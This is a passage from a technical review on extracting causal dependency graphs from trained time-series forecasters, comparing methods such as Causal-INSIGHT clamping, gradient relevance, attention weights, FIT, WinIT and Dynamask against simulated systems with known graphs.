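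LSTM forecasting networks trained with the optimiser Adam relied mainly on recent days, while those trained with another optimiser, Muon, also gave considerable weight to a band of days further back. Random variation between training runs does not explain such differences between optimisers. Cortesi and colleagues gave two optimisers the same starting weights and the same order of training data. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimisers' forecasts differed from each other by 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs of either optimiser. In these matched runs, forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the typical errors differed by less than 0.7%.

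Some of the evidence in the same paper has the f₃ problem. To draw response curves, Cortesi and colleagues set one past day's volatility up to four standard deviations from its mean and left every other day at its mean. Volatility persists from day to day, so real histories rarely look like this, and the curves may show differences that training never constrained. The differences between forecasts on held-out data do not have this problem. Cortesi and colleagues say the lag patterns describe the predictors and do not identify market mechanisms. A simple linear model built on average volatility over longer periods had the lowest error, so accurate forecasting did not require any of the networks' patterns.

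In most studies, a difference between two extracted graphs could come from the forecasters or from the extraction method. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore warns that differing attributions do not prove that two models have different internal causal mechanisms. Repeating the extraction on a single fixed forecaster shows how much of the variation comes from randomness in the method.

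In *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) avoid the extraction step by building the graph into the model. Their system, TRACE, describes each stretch of video by scores for named concepts, such as objects and actions. It learns a sparse graph of how the concepts affect one another from one stretch to the next, and uses it to forecast what a person will do. Retraining with different random seeds produced graphs with few arrows in common, although the shared arrows usually had the same sign. An analyst who trained the model once would therefore have good reason to doubt that a particular arrow would reappear if the model were retrained.

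The architecture also affects the graph. Knab and colleagues trained a control model with the same number of parameters but no graph. Its accuracy three steps ahead was within about three percentage points of TRACE's on all three video datasets, higher on one and lower on two. They also found that in a version with dense connections, each concept forecast three steps ahead had the equivalent of 87 to 91 equally influential inputs, compared with four to six in the sparse version.

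*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 neural architectures on 11 datasets. Models with nearly equal errors often forecast different paths, and sometimes forecast changes in opposite directions. Because the models received the same real histories, these disagreements show that they had learned different functions on the support of the data, but not which inputs were responsible.

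Similar variation occurs outside forecasting. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity can select different genes, and examines how training settings affect which genes researchers report.

### One-step responses and rollouts

A model trained to forecast one step ahead can forecast further by using its own forecasts as inputs, which is called a rollout. Changing an input changes the next forecast, and this change is called the one-step response. In a rollout, later forecasts also change as the model takes the altered forecasts as inputs and the effect spreads through other variables.

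Consider a forecaster with the coefficients of the two-variable example in the first section:

forecast of X(t) = 0.5·X(t−1)

forecast of Y(t) = 0.4·X(t−1) + 0.3·Y(t−1)

An analyst can raise the X input by one unit at the start and then let the rollout continue, or hold X one unit higher at every step by overriding the model's forecasts of X. The table shows the change in the forecast of Y.

| Steps ahead | X raised once | X held higher |
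|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The one-step response is the same in both cases and corresponds to the arrow in the model graph. Later values depend on the whole graph and on how long the change lasts. If the equations also describe the real process and all relevant variables are recorded, each column equals the effect of the matching intervention on the real system.

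Some forecasters predict several steps ahead directly, without feeding earlier predictions back in. One trained to predict Y two steps ahead from the same data would learn a weight of 0.32 on X. Its model graph would have an arrow from X to Y at a lag of two, whereas the system graph has only the one-step arrows that produce this effect. The model dependency graph in *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* covers forecasts at several horizons, and the paper describes all the graph's arrows as direct influences. At longer horizons, "direct" can mean only that the influence does not pass through another input, since it may well pass through variables at steps between the last recorded one and the forecast.

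Rollouts also carry the consequences of a false arrow to other series. Suppose the station without a pressure log also records a river that rises one hour after a storm:

river(t) = storm(t−1) + noise

Raising the barometer input by one unit raises the storm forecast for the next hour by 0.8, and the rollout then raises the river forecast for the following hour by 0.8. The arrow from storm to river is correct, and so is the size of its effect, but the arrow from barometer to storm is false. Moving the real needle would affect neither the storm nor the river. In a larger system, one false arrow can distort the rollout response of every variable downstream of it.

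Knab and colleagues used rollouts to correct TRACE's forecasts of human activity. They changed five concept scores and let the changes pass through the rollout, using information about which concepts would appear later in the video. This corrected 26% of the initially wrong forecasts on two datasets and 34% on a third, without spoiling any of the initially correct ones they tested. These results are upper limits, because information about the future wouldn't be available in practice. They show that TRACE's forecasts respond to its named concepts. But the edits changed only the model's scores, so they are not evidence that moving a pan in the filmed kitchen would change what the cook did next.

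A rollout can also miss a real effect if the forecaster predicts only averages. Take the earlier example in which X changes only the spread of Y, and let Z depend on the square of Y:

Y(t) = √(1 + X(t−1)²) · η(t)

Z(t) = Y(t−1)²

With the same noise η as before, setting X to 2 instead of 0 raises the average of Z two steps later from 1 to 5. But the forecast of Y is always 0, and feeding that forecast back in gives a forecast of 0 for Z, whatever X is. A forecaster that predicted Y's whole distribution could avoid this mistake by drawing many random values of Y from it and averaging the resulting forecasts of Z. A forecaster trained to predict Z two steps ahead directly could also avoid it.

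Errors also accumulate in rollouts. *A graph neural network surrogate model for mesh-based crashworthiness prediction* (2025) tests a network that predicts how vehicle panels deform in a crash. During training, each prediction started from the correct previous state, but in the test the network received its own predictions. Its error grew at each of 12 time steps with all four random seeds. Comparing a rollout after a model intervention with one from the unchanged inputs removes the errors they share. A constant error in each step cancels completely if the forecaster is linear with constant weights. With a nonlinear forecaster, the two rollouts may reach different inputs, on which the forecaster makes different errors, and part of the apparent response then comes from those errors.

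## Methods for extracting a dependency graph from a trained model

Most extraction methods first score each input for each forecast, then apply a rule that turns some of the scores into arrows. Errors can enter at either stage, so a method with good scores can still produce a poor graph.

### Clamping

Causal-INSIGHT needs only a forecaster's inputs and outputs, so it works with any architecture. Redden and colleagues set out these steps:

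1. Train the forecaster under a masking rule. To predict series j at time t, it may use the past of every series and the other series' values at time t, but not series j's own value at time t, which is the answer.
2. Freeze the forecaster, run it on the recorded data and store its forecasts.
3. Change the value of one series, i, at a single time step to x\*, and run the forecaster again. In the published experiments this is always the first time step, and x\* is usually the highest value that series i reaches in the data.
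4. Record how far each forecast moved: S(i, j, t) = |forecast of j at t with i clamped − forecast of j at t without the clamp|. Repeating this for every series fills the influence tensor, a three-dimensional table with an entry for each source i, target j and delay t.
5. For each source and target, find the peak, which is the largest response at any delay.
6. Rank the possible arrows by their peaks. Between any two series, drop the direction with the smaller peak. The top m arrows then form a candidate graph.
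7. Score the candidate graphs for different values of m and choose one.
8. Label each arrow with the delay at which its response peaked.

The other inputs keep their recorded values, so S measures one-step responses rather than the effects of a rollout. Each arrow has a single lag, so if a forecast of Y depends on X at lags one and three, the graph shows only the stronger dependence. An analyst can still read the other from the tensor.

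The score in step 7 is called Qbic, and lower values are better:

Qbic = Σⱼ [n·log(MSEⱼ) + λ·kⱼ·log(n)]

Here n is the number of forecast time points and kⱼ is the number of arrows into series j. MSEⱼ is the forecaster's mean squared error for series j when the analyst masks every series without an arrow into j. The second term penalizes each arrow. Redden and colleagues set λ to 0.4 and take the first stable minimum as m increases. With 1,000 time points, the penalty is 2.8 per arrow, so an arrow is worth adding if it lowers the MSE of its target series by more than about 0.28%.

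The forecaster from the first section, for example, predicts X as 0.5·X(t−1) and Y as 0.4·X(t−1) + 0.3·Y(t−1). Suppose the same equations generated the data, with independent noise of variance 1 in each. If both series are at 0 when the analyst clamps one of them to 4, the peaks are 2.0 for X → X, 1.6 for X → Y, 1.2 for Y → Y and 0 for Y → X. The table shows Qbic for 1,000 time points, with masked inputs set to their average of 0.

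| Arrows in the candidate graph | Error for X | Error for Y | Qbic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.42 | 636 |
| X → X | 1.00 | 1.42 | 351 |
| X → X, X → Y | 1.00 | 1.13 | 125 |
| X → X, X → Y, Y → Y | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 |

The last graph is correct. An arrow from Y to X would add 2.8 without lowering either error.

### The choices behind the clamp

The published formula clamps each series only once, at one moment, so the scores depend on the value each series had at that moment. Suppose X and W both range from 0 to 1 and have equal weights of 0.4 in the forecast of Y. If X is at 0.9 and W is at 0.1 when the analyst clamps each to 1, the forecast changes by 0.04 in response to X and by 0.36 in response to W. Redden and colleagues argue that clamping at any other time would give equivalent responses if the series are roughly stationary. But a stationary series can still have different values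 at different times, because only the distribution of its values stays the same. Averaging the responses to clamps at many time steps would largely remove the problem.

Extreme clamps can reveal thresholds that small ones may miss, such as the level at which a floodgate opens. They can also give the forecaster inputs unlike those in the data, because a slowly changing series does not jump to its maximum for one step and then return. Redden and colleagues tried clamp values from 0 to 1 and found that the accuracy of the graphs varied little, though extreme values gave the most consistent results. For simulated brain scans, they clamp to 0, which represents inactivity. The masking in the Qbic step also gives the forecaster inputs unlike its training data, which did not include cases with most of the series missing.

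Clamping one series at a time can miss inputs that act together, as Redden and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model bases its forecast on the lower of two gauge readings, A and B, and both read 0.3. Raising either one alone to 1 leaves the lower reading at 0.3, so the graph shows no arrow from either gauge, although the forecast depends on both. Testing every pair would find the dependency, but 50 series have 1,225 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous.

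The rule of one direction per pair is the most restrictive choice. The paper says that its framework allows feedback loops, but this rule removes every loop between two series and leaves only self-loops and loops of three or more. The cost is easy to count in Lorenz-96, a simulated climate system that Redden and colleagues use as a benchmark. Its ten variables form a ring, and each changes at the rate

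(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂)·Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ + F

where F is a constant. Each variable therefore has four causes, including itself, which makes 40 arrows. Every variable and its neighbour affect each other, so there are ten two-way pairs, and the rule discards at least 10 of the 40 arrows even if the forecaster has learned them all.

The rule can also give the wrong direction. When two series are correlated within a time step, the weights do not show which one is the cause, so the direction of the remaining arrow may depend on which series was further from its maximum when the clamp was applied.

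### Gradients

Gradient methods use the slope of a forecast with respect to each input. The theorem by Wang and colleagues uses G, the average squared slope of the best forecast, but their experiments estimate a related quantity with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the value of a forecast among the inputs by working backwards through the network. Each term in a weighted sum receives a share in proportion to its contribution, and a function of a single number passes its share back unchanged. The share that reaches an input is its relevance. A single backward pass computes all the relevances for one forecast, each as the product of an input and an adjusted slope.

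Wang and colleagues train a transformer on windows of L time steps from p standardised series, so each forecast has L × p inputs. They compute each input's relevance in many windows and average the absolute values. In a linear forecaster, relevance is the weight times the input, so a standard normal input with a weight of 0.5 has an average absolute relevance of 0.40. Ranking such inputs by average absolute relevance gives the same order as ranking by G.

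The two measures can rank inputs differently when the forecaster is nonlinear. In the forecast tanh(10·A) + 2·B, where A and B are standard normal, the first term rises steeply from about −1 to 1 as A passes zero. G is about 5.3 for A and 4 for B, because squaring gives great weight to the steep part of the curve. The average relevance is 0.94 for A and 1.60 for B. A method that kept only the strongest input would therefore choose A if it used G and B if it used average relevance.

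To draw the graph, Wang and colleagues keep the k inputs with the highest average relevance for each target. This top-k rule controls the number of arrows, but it gives k arrows even to a series of pure noise. The right k is also unknown in practice. In their simulations, each variable had three causes on average, and values of k far from three noticeably changed the accuracy on linear systems. The effect was smaller on nonlinear systems, where the transformer had not fully learned the structure.

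Their alternative scales each target's relevances to add up to 1 and keeps those above 1/(L × p), which is 0.02 for ten series and five lags. This threshold is the average relevance, so at least one input must exceed it unless all are equal. The rule therefore also assigns causes to a target that is pure noise. It becomes less precise as the window grows. A better option may be to rank the inputs within each window, combine the average and the spread of those ranks, and apply one cut-off to the whole graph. This lets some targets have many causes and others none, and Wang and colleagues found it more accurate when the number of causes varied.

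Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025), in *Transforming Causality*, estimate the slope of each forecast with respect to each input without looking inside the forecaster. They raise and lower each input by 0.05, on a scale where the middle 90% of its values span 0 to 1, and average the difference between the two forecasts over the training data. They then divide by the largest average for each target and draw an arrow wherever the result has an absolute value of at least 0.15. The strongest input always scores 1, so every target again gets at least one arrow.

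Their formulas take the absolute value only after averaging, so positive and negative slopes can cancel. In Lorenz-96, one of their benchmarks, the effect of Xᵢ₋₁ on Xᵢ over a short step is proportional to Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂. All the variables have the same long-run average, so this slope averages zero even though it is often large. Wang and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging absolute values.

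Gradients and moderate clamps often give similar results. When Wang and colleagues moved each input by one standard deviation, the average change in the forecast correlated strongly with relevance, especially for linear data. This was almost guaranteed in the linear case, because both measures are proportional to the input's weight. They differ more when the forecaster has thresholds or switches.

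### Attention weights

A transformer represents each input as a token, a list of numbers that it updates in every layer. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted mixture of tokens, with weights that add up to 1. Researchers have often treated these weights as a dependency graph because they form a table of which tokens go into each mixture.

Reading dependencies directly from attention weights is misleading in deep transformers because each layer mixes information from different variables. Suppose the token at Y's position takes 90% of its content from X and 10% from Y in the first layer. If the forecast then puts all its weight on that token in the second layer, the second layer's attention weights show a dependence on Y alone, although most of the information came from X. Multiplying the two layers' weights would correct this example, but real transformers also transform the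 tokens between layers and add each layer's output to its input, and the attention weights do not record either step.

Wang and colleagues found that attention scores revealed little about the learned structure in their deep transformers. In one-layer transformers, graphs from attention were much more accurate and closer to those from LRP, because each token still represents a single input when the layer mixes them. However, one-layer transformers recovered nonlinear and long-range dependencies less accurately than deeper ones.

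Within a single layer, too, an attention weight does not measure the size of an effect. A token can have a large weight but contain nothing that the rest of the network uses. The weights also add up to 1 even when no input helps to predict the target. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) cites a 2019 result by Jain and Wallace that attention weights can change significantly without affecting a model's predictions.

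Other methods build the graph into training instead of extracting it afterwards. Neural Granger models, such as cMLP and cLSTM, penalise the weights on each input series until many reach zero. TCDF combines convolutional networks with attention, and CausalFormer uses a one-layer transformer with attention and structural masks. If every weight on a series is exactly zero, the forecast cannot depend on that series for any input, so omitting its arrow is certain to be correct for that model. But Redden and colleagues object that these graphs are inseparable from the model's design, and the methods cannot explain a forecaster already in use. A penalty also affects which dependencies a forecaster learns. It may keep one redundant input and drop the other, as with the two identical pressure loggers.

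### Replacing inputs with plausible values

FIT, WinIT and Dynamask replace recorded values with plausible ones to avoid unrealistic inputs. They score individual observations, such as one patient's heart rate at one hour, so an analyst has to average the scores over many cases to draw a graph.

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed FIT for models that output a probability distribution at every time step. FIT compares three predictions made at time t. The full prediction uses everything recorded up to t, the old prediction uses only data from before t, and the partial prediction adds a single new observation to the old data. For the partial prediction, a second trained model, the generator, draws plausible values for the other new observations. The score is

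score = KL(full ‖ old) − KL(full ‖ partial)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. An observation that accounts for the whole change in the prediction gets the whole of the first term, while one that adds nothing scores zero.

A point forecaster does not output a distribution, so FIT cannot be applied to it directly. One remedy is to assume normal errors with constant variance σ², so that each KL term becomes the squared difference between two forecasts divided by 2σ². A more serious problem for a model graph is that FIT can assign importance to an input that the model ignores. Suppose loggers A and B always agree and the forecaster uses only A. Given B's new reading, the generator fills in the correct value for A, so the partial prediction equals the full one and B gets the same score as A. Conditional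 Shapley values can also assign importance to unused inputs.

FIT also scores an observation only by its effect on the prediction at the same time step. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe delayed effects as beyond the scope of their work, but most arrows in a forecaster's graph represent delayed effects. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) tests this limitation with a classifier whose correct label changes two steps after a spike in one series. On a measure of how well each method's scores pick out the spike, where 1 is perfect, FIT reached 0.80 when the label changed immediately but 0.002 with the delay.

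Their own method, WinIT, scored 0.996 on the delayed version. To find how much a value at time a matters for a prediction at a later time b, it subtracts one removal from another:

importance = (change after removing the series from a to b) − (change after removing it from a + 1 to b)

Removing only the value at time a would not be enough, because later values of the same series often reveal it. In the spike test, the spike gets a large score because the prediction changes when the removal starts at the spike but not when it starts one step later. The analyst has to choose how many steps to remove, and WinIT needed a window of at least three steps in this test.

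WinIT's generator uses only data from before time a, so its replacements can contradict what the other series did afterwards. If it replaces logger A's reading but leaves logger B's unchanged, the two readings differ, which never happens in the data. WinIT still gives B a score of zero if the forecaster does not use it, since removing B does not change the forecast.

Dynamask, by Crabbé and van der Schaar, learns a mask with a number m between 0 and 1 for every input. It replaces each input x with

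m·x + (1 − m)·(average of the same series at nearby times)

and adjusts the mask so that the forecast stays close to the original while only a chosen fraction of inputs keep their values. The analyst can then look for the smallest fraction that keeps the error below a set limit. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) calls this a preservation game, as opposed to a deletion game, which looks for the fewest inputs whose removal changes the prediction most. The two can disagree about redundant inputs. If a forecaster uses the higher of two equal readings, keeping either one preserves the forecast, but changing it requires lowering both.

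Dynamask tends to understate the importance of series that change slowly. If a river's level over three hours is 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 metres, replacing the middle value with the average of the three leaves it at 2.01, however heavily the forecast depends on it. The mask measures whether a value differs from its neighbours in a way that matters to the forecast, which is useful for explaining a sudden alarm but less useful for drawing a model graph.

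### Scores on the three toy forecasters

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* tested eleven methods on the toy forecasters from the previous section. The table gives each method's score for the older value, x₁. Forecaster f₁ ignores x₁, f₂ uses it, and f₃ uses it only in a term that is always zero on real data. By the paper's definition, the correct score is zero for f₁ and f₃ and above zero for f₂.

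| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The first four methods change or remove inputs, as clamping does, and the next four use slopes. All eight give x₁ credit in f₃. Causal-INSIGHT is not in the table, but it would also give x₁ credit, because the slope of f₃ with respect to x₁ is −0.25 in this test and clamping x₁ two units higher would move the forecast by 0.5. Whether this credit is a mistake depends on the purpose, since x₁ would start to matter if someone refilled the tank.

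FIT and WinIT make the opposite error and miss the real dependency in f₂. FIT's score for f₂ is unsurprising, since x₁ arrives a step before the forecast. Both methods return zero for f₁ and f₃, but this is weak evidence that they handle those cases properly, because a method that always returned zero would get the same results.

WinIT's published score of zero is harder to explain, because its formula should give a positive number. If x₁ is standard normal and all the constants are 0.5, which is consistent with the gradient scores, removing both values from f₂ changes the forecast by 0.72 on average. Removing only the later one changes it by 0.40, so x₁ should score the difference, 0.32. A window of one step would produce the published zero, because it would exclude the delayed effect. The same calculation for f₁ gives x₁ a score of 0.05 even though the forecaster doesn't use x₁, because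 the generator uses x₁ to estimate the missing x₂.

Dynamask is the only method that the paper marks as correct on all three, but its score for f₂ is just 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. TS-MULE has the same score for f₁, which the paper counts as a false arrow. A threshold high enough to exclude such small errors would also remove Dynamask's one true arrow.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that SHAP is not DAG-faithful in general. This holds for both marginal and conditional SHAP, but the proof sketch, which is presented as covering both, works only for conditional SHAP. Its argument is that, for a forecaster like f₁, SHAP must give credit to the older value because that value is correlated with the latest one. But marginal SHAP gives no credit to an input that the forecaster ignores, and KernelSHAP, which uses marginal values, scores 0.00 on f₁ in the paper's table. Marginal SHAP fails the paper's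 criterion on f₃.

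## Tests on systems whose causal graph is known

Researchers who extract a graph from a trained forecaster usually have no independent record of the model graph to check it against. They therefore score the extracted graph against the system graph, using simulated systems or real ones whose causal structure they know from other evidence.

### What the scores measure

Precision is the share of reported arrows that are true, and recall is the share of true arrows that a method reports. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 depends on which arrows the method keeps, whereas AUROC measures only how the method ranks the candidate arrows.

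A wrong arrow can appear because the recorded data support it even in the best possible forecast, because the forecaster has learned the data badly, or because the extraction method reports the forecaster's dependencies incorrectly. These errors can also cancel. At the weather station with no pressure log, an accurate method applied to a good forecaster reports a false arrow from barometer to storm, while a broken method that always returns an empty graph matches the true causal graph exactly.

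Simple systems make the scores easier to interpret, because a forecaster should learn them almost perfectly. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) tests its extraction method, KARMA, on five vector autoregressions with 2 to 14 arrows. KARMA found every arrow in the four smaller systems, though in one of them three of the ten arrows it reported were false. In the largest system, it missed four of the 14 arrows. Even with a system this simple, the score does not show whether the forecaster failed to learn those four arrows or KARMA failed to find them.

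When a model learns a graph during training, the rest of the model may not use that graph. *Forecasting Is Not Attribution* (2026) presents a system for advertising data that recovered known graphs better than an earlier system, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.67 in one comparison. According to the paper, better recovery does not imply that the decoder, which produces the output, uses the graph.

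### Causal-INSIGHT on simulated systems

Redden and colleagues tested their clamping method on 78 simulated datasets. Forty came from four small structures: a fork (one cause with two effects), a V (two causes of one effect), a mediator and a diamond (one cause that reaches its effect by two routes). Ten came from Lorenz-96, and 28 imitated brain scans of 5 to 50 regions.

The extracted graphs came from four kinds of forecaster. One of these, CausalFormer, has its own extraction procedure, so the first two columns of F1 scores compare two extraction methods on the same type of forecaster.

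| System | CausalFormer, own procedure | CausalFormer, clamping | LSTM, clamping | Convolutional network, clamping | Simple network, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Lorenz-96 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Diamond | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Mediator | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| V | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
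| Fork | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The choice of forecaster mattered more than the method used to infer causal links from it. On Lorenz-96, clamping scored 0.48 with a simple network and 0.73 with CausalFormer. Replacing CausalFormer's own procedure with clamping raised F1 by a median of only 0.014, which could easily be chance (p = 0.124).

For every type of system, at least one version of Causal-INSIGHT had the highest average F1 of all the methods tested. But the best forecaster varied between systems, and an analyst without the true graph would not know which to choose.

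Clamping identified the lags of arrows much more accurately than CausalFormer's own procedure. Delay precision is the share of correctly identified arrows that also have the correct lag. Across the 50 datasets with known lags, clamping raised delay precision by a median of 0.30 (p = 0.0000019). The gain was large partly because CausalFormer's own procedure did poorly, averaging 0.40 to 0.66. Two older methods, cMLP and TCDF, averaged at least 0.92 on all four small structures, where clamping CausalFormer averaged 0.60 to 0.86.

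The Lorenz-96 scores are less impressive when compared with that of a graph containing every possible arrow. Forty of the 100 possible arrows are true, so that graph would have an F1 of 0.57, or 0.50 if self-loops don't count. Three of the four forecasters scored no higher than 0.55. The one-direction rule caps F1 at about 0.86, even for a perfect forecaster.

As a control, Redden and colleagues shuffled the clamping responses at random before building the graph. On the larger brain-scan systems, the scores fell sharply, so the responses must have contained real information about the graph. The scores fell only slightly on Lorenz-96, which makes a good score on that system weak evidence that clamping works.

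They also compared the number of arrows chosen by Qbic, their selection score, with the number that would have maximised F1. On the brain-scan data, Qbic's graphs reached 91% of the maximum F1 on average. Most of the remaining error therefore came from the ranking of the arrows, which depends on both the forecaster and the clamping responses.

### A transformer with plenty of data

Wang and colleagues simulated much longer series, of 50,000, 100,000 or a million time steps. Their standard system had ten series with linear effects, lags of up to five steps and about three causes per series, and they changed one property at a time. They then trained a transformer on each dataset and kept the three most relevant inputs for each series.

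On the standard system, the transformer had an F1 of 0.95, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.91. This was the highest precision possible, because the systems had 27.3 true arrows on average and a rule that keeps three inputs for each of ten series always reports 30. The transformer ranked every true input in the top three, so all the error came from the rule. DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM, which fit linear models directly, did about as well, with F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98.

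The transformer had a larger advantage on nonlinear systems, although it was less accurate on them than on linear ones. The table gives average F1 scores. PCMCI is a method based on conditional independence tests, and Wang and colleagues ran it with a linear test.

| Form of the effects | Transformer | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Mixture of piecewise linear and monotonic | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
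| Small neural network plus noise | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Small neural network with noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Monotonic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

The comparison gives the transformer an advantage because its rule kept close to the true number of arrows, while the number reported by the other methods depended on their default settings. On a linear system with 100 series, PCMCI found every true arrow but added about 2,500 false ones, giving an F1 of 0.18. A stricter cut-off might have removed many of the false arrows. *BACE* (2025), which recovers known connections with a model trained only to forecast, also reports a score that uses the true number of arrows per series.

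Wang and colleagues also simulated systems whose graph changes over time by dividing each dataset into segments, each with its own random linear graph. With a million time steps, the transformer's F1 was 0.79 for two segments, 0.50 for five and 0.25 for ten. VAR-LiNGAM scored 0.56, 0.27 and 0.19.

With ten segments, the harder task was to work out from a few recent values which graph applied. A shortage of data within each segment does not explain the low score, because each had 100,000 steps and the transformer had learned a single linear graph from that much data or less. Telling the model which segment it was in made learning more efficient, and so did changing only a small part of the graph between segments.

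### What happened when variables were hidden

The transformer's F1 also fell as Wang and colleagues hid more variables. They conclude that transformers tend to learn false links when variables are hidden. The theory of hidden common causes predicts this, but their figures have another explanation.

| Hidden variables | True arrows between recorded series | False arrows, transformer | F1, transformer | F1, DYNOTEARS | False arrows, PCMCI |
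|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3 | 2.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 25.1 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 7.3 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 31.0 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 35.0 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 52.7 |

In every row, the rule selected 30 arrows for the transformer, and recall was 1.00. The systems with more hidden variables had fewer true arrows between the recorded series, so more of the 30 were false. A perfect ranking would have produced the same scores, so the decline in precision doesn't show whether the transformer learned any false dependencies.

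The other methods provide better evidence. PCMCI's false arrows doubled, which suggests that the hidden variables created extra dependencies in the data. DYNOTEARS, which penalises weak links, produced no false arrows at any level, so these dependencies were probably weak. A system with strong and persistent hidden causes would be a harder test.

Wang and colleagues then passed the transformer's graph to L-PCMCI, a method that allows for hidden common causes, and restricted its search to the arrows already in the graph. Accuracy improved substantially. But removing any of the graph's surplus arrows would raise F1, whether or not a hidden variable had caused them. The improvement shows that L-PCMCI is a useful filter, but not that it corrected for hidden common causes.

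### Pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecaster has learned from a large collection of time series and can forecast new ones without further training, which is called zero-shot use. If such a model also revealed the causal graph of a new system, an analyst could skip training a model on that system.

Wang and colleagues tried this with Chronos-2, a recent pretrained model, on three linear datasets. Its zero-shot forecasts were good but not perfect, and its graphs were poor compared with those from transformers trained on the data, partly because Chronos-2 lacked a good way to distinguish the series. Adding a random label for each series improved the graphs even without training, and fine-tuning a small part of the model improved both the forecasts and the graphs. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models are "noisy zero-shot discoverers" and may not yet be practical for real data.

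Crimi and Brovelli (2025), in *Prediction and Causality of Functional MRI and Synthetic Signal*, used another pretrained model, TimesFM, to forecast each series from its own past. They then tested whether earlier values of a second series could predict the forecast errors. TimesFM does not receive the second series when it forecasts the first, so an arrow between them describes a relationship in the data, not a dependency of TimesFM.

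On a simulated chain of three series, the TimesFM method and an ordinary Granger test both had an accuracy of 0.875. In the published table, TimesFM has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75, while the Granger test has 0.80 and 1.00. But according to the text, the errors were the other way around: TimesFM added a false arrow from the first series to the third, and the Granger test missed true arrows. On networks of ten series, TimesFM reported more true arrows than the Granger test, but also more false ones.

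### Five tests of a claim about forecasting models

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) checked their own early results in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*. They had trained Mamba, a neural network that carries a running summary of the past, to predict the next value of each series, and its weights seemed to reveal the causal graph.

Their method uses only the first and last layers of the model. The matrix W_in converts the K series into d internal numbers, and W_out converts internal numbers back into K forecasts. The score for each arrow is an entry of

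S = |W_out · W_in|

In a linear model with nothing between these layers, this product contains the exact coefficients of the forecast. Mamba has processing between them, which the product leaves out. Suppose X enters as the first internal number and W as the second, the middle of the network swaps the two, and the forecast of Y uses only the second. The forecast then depends on X, but the product shows an arrow from W. A bad score could therefore mean that Mamba had learned the wrong dependencies or that the product had misrepresented them.

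The first test compared five architectures on six kinds of simulated data. A linear model matched or beat Mamba on every dataset. On a three-variable Lorenz system, for example, the linear model's AUROC was 0.94 and Mamba's was 0.52, which is close to guessing. Lade and colleagues concluded that the method had worked because it amounted to a linear regression on the previous time step.

The model was also compared with standard linear regressions whose settings had been tuned. In 48 comparisons on short series of 150 or 300 steps, the model produced the better graph in six and the better forecast in none. On another set of simulations with 20 series, lasso had an AUROC of 0.98 and the model had 0.73. Since the model was a relatively poor forecaster, these results provide little evidence about the graphs of accurate forecasters.

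The third test used Lorenz-96, climate data and the prices of ten investment funds. On Lorenz-96, Mamba's AUROC was 0.722, compared with 0.986 for PCMCI and 0.979 for a simple Granger test. A version of the method with a separate input matrix for each lag reached 0.916. The paper's text calls Mamba the worst method, but PCMCI+ has a lower score in the table, 0.669. The paper also calls Lorenz-96 a real benchmark with 90 arrows, but it is a simulation, and its equations produce only 30 of the 90 possible arrows between ten different variables.

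The climate data consisted of six monthly indices from 1962 to 2024. Lade and colleagues took the true arrows from the climate literature and at first included arrows in both directions between ENSO and SOI. These two indices measure the same physical signal with opposite signs, so neither causes the other. Removing the two arrows changed the ranking completely:

| Method | AUROC with the ENSO–SOI arrows | AUROC without them |
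|---|---|---|
| Simple Granger test | 0.819 (1st of 6) | 0.605 (6th) |
| Mamba | 0.792 (4th) | 0.864 (1st) |
| PCMCI | 0.771 (5th) | 0.704 (2nd) |

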